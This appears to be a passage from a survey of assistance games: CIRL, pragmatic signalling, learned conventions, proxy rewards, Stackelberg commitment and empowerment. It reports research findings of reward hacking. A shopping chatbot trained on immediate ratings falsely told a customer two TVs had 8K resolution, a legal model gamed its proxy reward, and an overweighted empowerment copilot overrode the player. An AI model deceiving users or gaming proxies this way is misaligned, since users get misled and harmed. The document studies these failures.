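The coordinator has to choose among a very large number of rules. A rule assigns one of the user's actions to each possible goal θ, so |A_U| actions and |Θ| goals give |A_U|^|Θ| rules. Three actions and six goals already give 729.

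Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the search through these rules is unnecessary. The calculation works backwards from the last step, so the assistant's later reactions are already available when it reaches an earlier step. The user knows θ and sees the state. For each θ, the user's best action therefore follows directly:

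V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_U of Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_U, a_A) · V_{σ(a_U)}(s′, θ)

Here σ is a plan for the assistant, made up of an action a_A for now and a further plan σ(a_U) for each action the user might take. V_σ(s, θ) is the return of this plan for a user with goal θ. The maximum picks the action that such a user would choose if they knew how the assistant would react. The computer now compares only the assistant's actions at each step, and the result is still optimal. If users make mistakes, an average over their likely actions replaces the maximum, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value to the user.

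Malik and colleagues tested their method on a game in which two cooks prepare a dish that only one of them knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older method took 394.5 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs solved the game with six in 0.3 seconds. Approximate versions handled a game of about 10 billion states, which is still far smaller than the tasks people bring to an assistant.

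Some behaviour in the solutions looks odd. In one game, the user wants either a sandwich, made of bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. At each step, the user and the assistant each prepare one ingredient or nothing. The assistant starts with meat. A user who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a step, but preparing bread or meat might confuse the assistant because soup needs them too. When the user does nothing, the assistant infers that they want a sandwich, because a user who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

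With simulated users, pairs that used such signals always cooked the right dish. When the user acted as if alone and the assistant interpreted them accordingly, pairs failed up to half of the time. But an assistant that expects signals does worse without them. In a version with four recipes, also with simulated users, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time if the user gave signals, even imperfectly. They succeeded about 70% of the time if a rational user gave none, and about 40% if the user gave none and also made mistakes.

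### One block to say which shape

A failure to communicate can also leave users unable to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper by Lazarski and Fisac from July 2026, shows this with a game in which a user and an assistant stack blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The user places the third block and the assistant the fourth. The user wants one of two shapes:

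- The low shape needs both new blocks at the side.
- The tall shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block costs 1.

A *literal* assistant assumes that the user builds as if alone. On this assumption, a user who wants the low shape always places the third block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half of the time. Let b be the assistant's initial belief in the low shape. After the user has placed a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

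b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

The assistant cannot get past this ceiling by assuming a more rational user, because even a perfectly rational builder of the tall shape has no reason to prefer one order to the other. More generally, if the true goal has k equally good first actions and the rival goal has m, including those k, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The assistant places its block at the side only if its belief in the low shape is above ½, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3, so the assistant places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user starts on top instead, the assistant adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A user who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it.

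The way out is for each party to think about the other. Suppose the user expects a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. For b = 0.2, the user can then expect these total rewards:

| The user wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

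Users who want the tall shape now prefer to start on top, because that removes all doubt about their goal. Only those who want the low shape start at the side. A *pragmatic* assistant, which interprets the user as trying to inform it, therefore becomes certain that the user wants the low shape when it sees a block at the side. This works for any initial belief, so the ceiling no longer applies.

The reasoning depends on the imagined assistant's mistakes. If the assistant never made any, it would complete the tall shape regardless, and the user would have nothing to gain from either choice. With the precision parameter at 10 instead of 1, the differences within each row of the table shrink to about 0.0025. A perfectly rational user would still act on differences that small, but a real one would hardly notice them. Lazarski and Fisac also describe the solution more simply, as a convention that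 both sides find natural, much as two people who have to guess a meeting time might both choose noon. People may be able to find such a convention without doing the calculation.

Their theorem covers games that meet two conditions at the current state and belief:

- Every goal has at least one signalling action, which a teaching user with this goal would choose and a teaching user with any other goal would not.
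- Signalling is free, so that after the signal the pair can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

In the limit where both players are perfectly rational, one round of this reasoning then produces the team optimum. The user's first action reveals the goal, so the hindsight calculation is exact and the rest of the game goes as if the assistant had always known the goal. No pair of policies can do better than that. The time needed to find the policies grows only in proportion to the number of goals and to the number of actions on each side.

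These conditions are hard to meet. Each goal needs its own signalling action, so the user must have at least as many actions as there are goals. If the user could want any of 226 folders, they would need a choice of 226 different first clicks. The paperclip game does not meet the conditions either, because the informative choice slightly reduces the user's reward. Lazarski and Fisac leave to later work any games in which one action only narrows the goals down to a few.

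### Do people teach?

An assistant that expects to be taught can go wrong with someone who is just getting on with the job. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: taking a teacher literally or taking an ordinary user for a teacher. For any game with a shared reward, they proved that

J(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ J(teaching, literal) ≥ J(literal, literal) ≥ J(literal, pragmatic),

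where the user comes first in each pair and the assistant second. The proof needs one line per inequality. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching user. A teaching user does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does, since improving on that is what defines teaching here. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal user.

Applied to the block game with b = 0.2, and with an assistant that no longer makes mistakes, the ranking looks like this:

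| Expected reward | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching user | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal user | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 if the user teaches and loses 0.4 if the user doesn't. It loses because half of the literal users who want the tall shape start at the side, and it builds the wrong shape for them. If b is only 0.05, the possible gain falls to 0.1 and the possible loss grows to 0.85. So expecting the user to teach is most dangerous when the assistant already has a good idea of what the user wants.

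Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost participants 2 points per step. Some participants simply collected points. The others knew that another person would watch their route, learn from it and earn them a bonus. These participants often took detours over several safe colours or walked in loops on safe tiles. The researchers used algorithms to try to infer from each route which colours were safe.

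As the theory predicts, the pragmatic algorithm did worse with ordinary participants than the literal algorithm did with teachers. Unexpectedly, the literal algorithm also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with teachers, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic algorithm did better, so the problem must lie in how real people differ from the model.

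One difference is that not everyone taught. The teaching model better described only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic algorithm's accuracy fell to 90% but stayed above the literal algorithm's. Real teachers must therefore have deviated from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways too, and the literal algorithm was less sensitive to these.

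A more accurate model of the teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring goals. Inferring a goal depends on how much more likely an action is under that goal than under the others, and a model can distort this comparison even if it accurately predicts how a user with a given goal will act.

The experiment is limited evidence about assistants because the participants were teaching another person, gave only one demonstration, and could not see how the learner interpreted it. With an assistant that reacts immediately, people can notice a misunderstanding and change how they act. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study of people working with a robot, but they call that study very preliminary.

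Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the model of the user is wrong, a pragmatic assistant gives the user more control because it responds more strongly to what the user does. The block game supports this argument. A user who knows how the pragmatic assistant reacts can get either shape from any starting belief, while a user who wants the low shape may have no way to get it with a literal assistant.

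The reply does not contradict the ranking, since someone who doesn't know the convention still does worse on average with the pragmatic assistant. The reply matters most for people who use an assistant often enough to learn how it reacts. Milli and Dragan conclude instead that the assistant should be kept simple so that people can learn to teach it. The ranking gives some support for this, because a literal assistant never does worse when its user starts to teach. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with people who are used to the assistant.

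### Learning to understand each other

If a user and an assistant don't start with a shared convention, they may develop one through repetition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, study a game of T rounds. In each round, the user has a preference θ_t, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

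They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the rewards earned with those of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

regret = α · max over π_U, π_A of Σ_t r(π_U, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_U,t, π_A,t; θ_t)

The first sum is what the pair could have earned if they had settled on the best convention before the first round, and the second is what they did earn. The factor α lowers the target to a fraction of the first sum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α at 1 − 1/e, about 63%, and give efficient learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of what the best convention would have earned.

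The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of choosing what each of the user's signals should mean. Suppose the user has five gestures and the assistant can fetch any one of fifty toolboxes. The two must agree on a toolbox for each gesture so that the five boxes together hold as many as possible of the tools the user may need. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. No efficient learning algorithm can beat this bound in the assistance game either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. The limit applies to the worst case, and many actual games are easier.

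The user's algorithm uses the preferences so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for the user and one for the assistant. It follows the user's policy and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error which response to each user action earns the most reward, and adapts quickly when the meaning of an action changes. If the two also agree beforehand on a code that lets the user send the assistant a new policy, the regret grows only with the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is then about 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the code.

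The user has the harder job, since their algorithm plans for both sides. People will not run it, so the theorem does not predict how well an assistant will perform with an actual person. The assistant's half is more practical, because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward.

But this algorithm does need the reward, so an assistant without such feedback cannot use it. The paper's abstract mentions only that the assistant observes the user's actions, but in the model the assistant also sees the reward after every round. The interface in *ASHA* also gets feedback, from users who press a button to mark success or failure. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) describes an alternative for a helper that sees neither the objective nor its values, and proves that it converges to optimal policies through repeated interaction.

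The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how it can fail when the sequence does. Suppose there are ten possible preferences and nine user actions, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant guesses the preference. In hindsight, some fixed convention always gets at least 90% of the rounds right. But an opponent who watches the game and picks the preferences can always find one that the pair will recognise at most half of the time, because the two players choose their policies independently and cannot coordinate their random choices. The pair then earns at least 0.4 less per round on average than the best fixed convention, however long it plays, and cannot reach even 63% of that convention's reward. A real user's preferences can change in response to what the assistant does, even though nobody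 is choosing them to defeat it, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

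## Third view: an assistant with a reward function of its own

Both views so far give the assistant the user's own reward. Gori and colleagues also define the best assistance by this reward, but they model assistance as a POSG, which lets the assistant have a different reward. They do this partly because the assistant usually has no access to r_U,k, so it has to maximise something else. Even an assistant with access might also reason differently from the user, for example by giving more weight to the long term than a user who prefers quick gains.

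The definition and the model are compatible because the two reward functions have different roles. The designer writes r_A, and the assistant follows the policy that maximises

J_A(π_U, π_A) = E[ Σ_k r_A,k ].

The user return J_U then measures how good this policy is. In principle r_A can contain anything the designer cares about, including the operator's revenue, but the assistant is good only to the extent that its policy has a high J_U, even if its J_A is high.

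Designers who write r_A by hand often include a reason to hold back. In *More Than Irrational*, the assistant receives the reward for the task minus a penalty for intervening. *Smart Help* (2024) describes a simulated household robot that receives 20 points for finishing one of the user's goals but loses 30 if the user could have managed alone. If q is the probability that the user could have, finishing the goal is worth 20 − 30q on average, leaving aside the penalties for wasted steps and unfinished tasks, so helping raises the robot's expected reward only if q is below two thirds. Someone who could carry the plates but would rather sit down gets no help, because this r_A includes the designers' opinion of what is good for users.

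### Whose patience counts

An assistant can also have long-term reasons to hold back. *When not to help* (2025) studies an assistant that may withhold advice even though the advice is always right. Following such advice can only improve the decision at any single step, so the reason to withhold it depends on later steps, when the user must still be willing to listen.

More often, the long term gives the assistant a reason to push the user. Suppose a user could spend the evening filling in a tax form. The work has a reward of −6 today and brings a refund worth 10 tomorrow. The user halves the value of everything that comes later than today, so to them the form is worth −6 + ½ · 10 = −1, and they would rather do nothing, which is worth 0. Without the discount, the sum is −6 + 10 = +4. The momentary rewards are the same in both calculations, but an assistant that uses the user's discount should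 leave the form closed, while one that uses the plain sum should open it.

The formula for the best assistance does not determine which calculation to use. Gori and colleagues leave the discount factor implicit in the reward, so r_U may or may not include the user's impatience. An assistant that gets the user to fill in the form lowers J_U if impatience is included, which makes it a bad assistant by definition, but raises J_U by 4 if it is not. Their example of an assistant that makes up for short-sightedness therefore counts as assistance only if J_U gives the future more weight than the user does when choosing. But then the assistant doesn't need a separate reward, because it can maximise J_U and treat the user's short-sightedness as a suboptimal π_U, as on the first view.

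How the user discounts also matters. Suppose someone had asked them about the form yesterday. If they halve the value of anything later than the current day, however long the delay, then both the work and the refund were halved, and the form was worth ½ · (−6 + 10) = +2. They wanted to do it then but don't want to tonight. If they instead halve the value once for each day of delay, the form was worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 yesterday, so they were against it then too. An assistant that opens the form carries out the first user's earlier plan, but for the second user it needs some other justification for counting the refund in full. Whether it may act against the user's present choice in either case is a separate question.

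### The same reward, different beliefs

A user and an assistant can have the same goal and still disagree about how to reach it. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) gives both parties the same reward function but different transition functions. The assistant's transition function, T_A, is correct, while the user's, T_U, may be wrong. Each party calculates expected returns with its own function, so they can rank the same policies differently. In one example, a driver who shares control of a car with the assistant overestimates the risk of an accident, and can override the assistant but incurs a penalty for doing so.

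The assistant commits to a policy first. The user learns what this policy is and responds with whatever looks best according to T_U. The assistant chooses its commitment with this response in mind:

max over π_A of J(B(π_A), π_A; T_A), where B(π_A) = argmax over π_U of J(π_U, π_A; T_U)

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the assistant as leader and the user as follower. Dimitrakakis and colleagues think of the response as the end point of the user's gradual adaptation to the assistant, and they do not claim that people plan as the follower in such a game would.

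A constructed example with three lanes shows what the assistant gains by knowing the user's mistake:

| Lane | True value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 2 |
| middle | 8 | 4 |
| slow | 5 | 5 |

Overriding puts the car in the slow lane and reduces the reward by 2, which leaves 3. A naive assistant, which assumes that the driver shares its view, chooses the fast lane. The driver expects only 2 there, so the driver overrides and gets 3, less than the 5 from taking the slow lane without an assistant. An assistant that knows what the driver believes chooses the middle lane. The driver expects 4 there, which is more than 3, so the driver does not override and gets 8.

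The assistant can do slightly better if the driver has to decide before seeing the lane and knows only the odds. If the assistant chooses the fast lane with probability q and the middle lane otherwise, the driver expects 4 − 2q, which is above 3 when q is below ½. The true value is 8 + 2q, so the assistant can raise it to just under 9.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of the highway and of a second task, in which the two parties gather food and maintain a shelter. Assistants that allowed for the user's mistaken model did much better than the naive one. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive assistant did worse than letting the user's mistaken model control everything, because the user incurred the penalty and the outcome was otherwise the same. When the penalty was large, users intervened less and the results came closer to the optimum. In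 the lane example, a driver facing a penalty of more than 3 would not override the assistant even in the fast lane. Randomising improved the results only slightly more.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the naive assistant falls short of the team optimum by at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where d measures how far apart the two transition functions are. For each state and action, one adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, and d is the largest such sum. The simulations used γ = 0.95, which makes the bound 800d. Since the highest possible return is 20, no policy can lose more than that, and the bound is informative only if d is below 0.025. This means the user must misplace less than 1.25 percentage points of probability for every state and action. In the published NIPS reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017),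 one reviewer complained of getting no sense of how tight the bounds were.

Computing the best commitment is also hard. The user's choice at each step depends on what the assistant has committed to do later, so the assistant can't plan from the present state alone. Dimitrakakis and colleagues propose an algorithm that works backwards from the last step, but it finds only an approximate solution.

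In these simulations the assistant knew the user's mistaken model exactly, which a real assistant would not. Experiments in *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, suggest that an assistant can be useful even if its beliefs about the user's model are inaccurate. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) presents an assistant that initially knows neither the user's reward nor their biases. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better when it inferred the biases than when it ignored them.

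Mathematically, a disagreement about facts is just as general as a disagreement about rewards, though it may seem milder. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player game with two reward functions can be turned into one with a single reward function and two transition functions. The table of lanes makes this plausible, because its two columns could equally describe two people who agree about the risks but differ in how much they like speed.

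### What counts as a solution

Solving the game means finding the team optimum when there is one shared reward, but the aim is less clear when there are two. Gori and colleagues mention three candidates: maximising the average of the two returns, keeping the returns close to each other, or finding a Nash equilibrium. The first two make little sense for assistance if r_A is only the designer's tool, because they could require the user to give something up to raise J_A.

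The Nash equilibrium is the usual choice. For separate rewards it requires that

J_U(π_U, π_A) ≥ J_U(π_U′, π_A) and J_A(π_U, π_A) ≥ J_A(π_U, π_A′)

for every alternative π_U′ and π_A′. Gori and colleagues give the usual argument for it, which is that both parties can accept such a pair of policies and may realistically end up there.

For assistance, though, the equilibrium can be bad. Suppose the driver and the assistant in the lane example choose at the same time, each going by their own column of the table. If there is any chance the driver will leave the controls alone, the assistant does best to choose the fast lane, but then the driver does best to override. The driver therefore always overrides in every equilibrium, and the result is 3. If the assistant can commit to the middle lane, the result is 8.

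The commitment helps because it prevents the assistant from switching to the fast lane once the driver has let go of the controls. Designers are in a good position to make such commitments, since they fix the assistant's policy before anyone uses it. But users also have to know the policy and trust that the next update won't change it.

Commitment also makes the choice of r_A more important. A committed assistant maximises J_A(B(π_A), π_A), so it accounts for how its policy will change the user's behaviour and uses this to raise its own return. This can do harm if r_A differs from what the user wants, though it does none in the lane example, where the assistant shares the user's reward and has better information.

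### What a proxy reward costs

An assistant that cannot access r_U maximises a *proxy reward* in its place. To see what this can cost the user, take π_U as fixed again and write J_U(π) and J_A(π) for the two returns when the assistant follows π. Let π* be the best policy for the user and π̂ the one with the highest proxy return. If J_A and J_U differ by at most ε for every policy, then

J_U(π̂) ≥ J_A(π̂) − ε ≥ J_A(π*) − ε ≥ J_U(π*) − 2ε.

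The first and last steps use the assumption about ε, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. The user therefore loses at most 2ε. The worst case occurs when the proxy overvalues the chosen policy by ε and undervalues the best one by ε.

The returns cover the whole interaction, so small errors add up. If r_A is wrong by at most 0.1 per step, the two returns can differ by 10 after 100 steps, and the user can lose up to 20.

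The loss can also be much smaller than 2ε. Let e(π) = J_A(π) − J_U(π) be the amount by which the proxy overvalues a policy. For any policy π′ whose proxy return is no higher than that of π̂,

J_U(π′) − J_U(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π′).

If the error is the same for all policies, the right-hand side is zero and the user loses nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same constant still ranks everything correctly. The harm comes from errors that vary between policies, especially when the proxy overvalues the chosen policy.

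Maximisation tends to select such policies. Suppose a designer has 100 candidates and the proxy scores 99 of them correctly, the best of which has a user return of 10. The last has a user return of −5, but the proxy scores it at 11. The average error is only 0.16, and a test on a randomly chosen policy would find no error 99 times out of 100. The assistant chooses the misscored policy, and the user gets 15 less than under the best one. The bound still holds, because ε is the largest error, 16, but a designer who used the average error as ε would have expected a loss of at most 0.32.

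In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy trained to maximise average speed earns a lower true reward than typical human driving. Average speed looks like a good proxy for what drivers want because, when people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. Optimisation led the policy away from the normal driving in which that correlation existed.

This is why a bad proxy can do more harm when the optimiser is more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

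More data about the user makes it safe to optimise further, but this limit rises slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a language model. Each proxy picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 new answers to a question. A much larger reward model stood in for the users, supplying the comparisons and scoring the chosen answers. The highest true reward that a proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiment did not include real users, who may be less consistent than a reward model.

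### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from using a common proxy, the user's satisfaction right after a conversation. Their assistant is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products. The user cannot see these features and has one requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The user's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product that fails the requirement. If the product meets it, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

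The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the rater in both cases. Then 200 people used one version or the other in ten shopping scenarios, with these average results:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
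|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| User's utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first version got almost the same immediate rating as the second (0.37 against 0.345, on a scale from −1 to 1), but its users would have been better off on average if they had bought nothing. The inequality for e(π) shows that the loss comes from errors in these ratings. The first version's rating is 0.53 too high and the second's is 0.085 too low, a difference of 0.615, which is slightly more than the 0.59 that users lost in utility.

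The error is large because the assistant can influence it. Users rate the conversation by what they expect from the product, and the chatbot can raise their expectations without finding a better product. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Hindsight ratings remove this incentive because they are based on a simulated outcome that does not depend on what the chatbot said, though the simulation may be inaccurate.

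The participants chose from a few fixed questions and received answers generated in advance, and the researchers assigned their requirements, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real shops. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model for legal questions, with no customers involved. The model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

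Hindsight ratings work well for a television because a single fact determines whether it meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may not be enough when advice has consequences over many stages.

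## Fourth view: helping without estimating the user's reward

Under the fourth view, the assistant does not estimate the user's reward, so it avoids wrong estimates. It tries to increase what the user can bring about, and leaves the choice of outcome to the user.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The user wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the user's goal mistakenly concludes that it is B and opens only that door. A robot that looks at the user's options opens both B and C, so the user can go through C even though the robot never inferred that goal. It leaves A closed because the user would not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

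The case for this approach is strongest when goals are numerous or hard to list. An assistant that keeps a belief about θ can have the wrong list of goals or the wrong user model. Du and colleagues also argue for the approach when the goal is known. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Both achieve the goal, but only clearing a path leaves the person in control of how they get there.

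### Counting doors in bits

Empowerment measures how much information the user's action a_U carries about the state s′ that follows. The standard measure for this is mutual information:

I(a_U; s′) = H(s′) − H(s′ | a_U)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before the user's action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

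Suppose a user is about to leave a room and is equally likely to choose any of four actions. If only one door is open, every action takes the user through it, so the next state is certain and empowerment is 0 bits. If four doors are open and each action leads reliably through a different one, knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the next state from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to 0, so empowerment is 2 bits.

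If a faulty lift replaces the doors and takes the user to one of four floors at random, whichever button they press, both terms are 2 bits, so empowerment is 0. The user may end up on any of the four floors but can't control which.

The mutual information also depends on the user's habits. If the user takes one of the four doors 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, it is about 1.36 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally defined empowerment in 2005 as the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, so it stays at 2 bits. Myers and colleagues instead use the value under the user's actual policy and call it *effective empowerment*. In practice, a_U can also be a series of actions and s′ a state several steps later.

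### A trapped user and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues give the assistant the reward

r_A = r_task + c · (empowerment of the user),

where r_task covers whatever does not depend on the user's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment.

They first tested the idea on a grid where blocks trap a simulated user who is trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant can move the blocks. They compared it with assistants that infer the goal from the user's movements, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful runs:

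| Assistant | User trapped in a corner | User trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all the spaces on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the user's goal works better than increasing empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct, because the user reaches the goal sooner. When the list is long or wrong, inference sometimes fails completely because the assistant pushes a block onto the true goal and the user stops next to it. Since the user no longer moves, the assistant learns nothing more and leaves the block there. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block because it limits where the user can go.

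Computing empowerment takes too long for a system that has to learn while someone is using it, so Du and colleagues used a proxy in their study with people. The computer simulates ten random continuations from each state and takes the variance of the final positions. The variance measures how varied the outcomes are, not how well the user controls them, so the faulty lift could get a high score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is reasonable only if random disturbances are small and about equally strong everywhere.

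Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags adjusted their controls. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained using the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it, in varying order. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without, a statistically significant difference. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

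Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site during training. The study therefore shows that empowerment is useful alongside the user's reward, but not that it can replace it. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and kept the craft hovering because a craft in the air can still go anywhere.

### Learning how much the user's actions matter

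Random continuations become less informative as the task grows. Myers and colleagues replaced them with an estimate learned from experience. Their assistant maximises

E(π_U, π_A) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_U,t; s⁺ | s_t) ],

where s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. With γ = 0.9, that time is ten steps ahead on average. The sum gives the assistant a reason to accept little influence for the user now if this leads to more later.

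The training method, empowerment via successor representations, repeats four steps:

1. The user and the assistant act together, and the computer records what happens.
2. One neural network learns to pick out the state that really came later from a batch of others. It sees the current state and both parties' actions.
3. A second network learns the same task without seeing the user's action.
4. The difference between their scores becomes the assistant's reward, and the assistant learns by trial and error to increase it.

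The difference estimates how much the user's action changed the probability of what followed. In the four-door example, the room the user enters has a probability of 1 given the action and ¼ without it. The ratio is 4, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits, as before. The assistant has to observe the user's actions, but it doesn't need a list of goals or a theory of how goals lead to actions.

In the block grid with two blocks, the new method ended up as good as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then turned to Overcooked, a cooking game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitates human players stood in for the user. The average scores were:

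| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real users, the new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its lead over reward inference is less impressive than it looks, because reward inference did no better than the random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A stronger version of reward inference might have done as well as the new method.

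In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although filling a second, nearly full pot would have finished a soup sooner. Following the user's lead made the user's own action have more effect.

### A minimum for the user's return

Increasing someone's influence is only assistance in the sense of the definition if it raises J_U. Myers and colleagues prove a connection between the two:

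√E ≤ (β/e) · J̄_U

J̄_U is the user's return averaged over many possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how strongly the user favours better actions. The result holds if γ is close enough to 1 and every state remains reachable.

The proof uses the user's goal as an intermediate step. In the long run, the user's actions carry at most as much information about the future as they do about the goal. They carry information about the goal only if some actions are worth more to the user than others. So if the actions have a lot of influence, the user must have something to gain by choosing well.

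With β = 10, an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average return of at least 0.14, and an empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.27. These are only minimums, so the actual return could fall from 0.6 to 0.4 while empowerment rises from 0.25 to 1 without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that on average no state is worth more than another. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the same assumption to justify empowerment as a measure of an agent's own ability. For a folder assistant, this assumption would mean that people want an empty folder as often as the one containing their tax returns.

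Suppose a user stands in a hall, and the assistant has time either to unlock the kitchen or to clear the way to four storerooms. If the user is equally likely to want any of the five rooms, the assistant should clear the way to the storerooms, which helps 80% of the time. But if the user wants the kitchen 90% of the time, clearing the way to the storerooms helps only 10% of the time.

The original measure is still higher for opening the storerooms, since the user can then end up in five places, counting the hall, instead of two. Effective empowerment, which accounts for the user's habits, is also higher for the storerooms. With the kitchen unlocked, the user goes there 90% of the time and otherwise stays in the hall, which gives 0.47 bits. With the storerooms open, the user stays in the hall 90% of the time and otherwise goes to one of four rooms, which gives 0.67 bits. The second figure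 is higher because the user's rare visits are spread over four rooms.

Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of rewards if a correction term favours the states that people are more likely to want. To calculate this term, the designer needs to know which states those are. This requires less information than knowing what one particular user wants, but it brings an estimate of people's rewards back into the objective.

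### Keeping options open until the user speaks

An assistant may also have to act before the user has said what they want. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* calls this a delayed specification game. The assistant knows the probabilities of the possible reward functions but learns nothing about the true one until the user reveals it, at a time the assistant cannot influence. A taxi driver between fares is in a similar position, not yet knowing where the next passenger will want to go.

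If the user reveals the reward with probability p at each step, the best policy until then maximises a simple substitute reward:

r′(s) = (1 − p) · r̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

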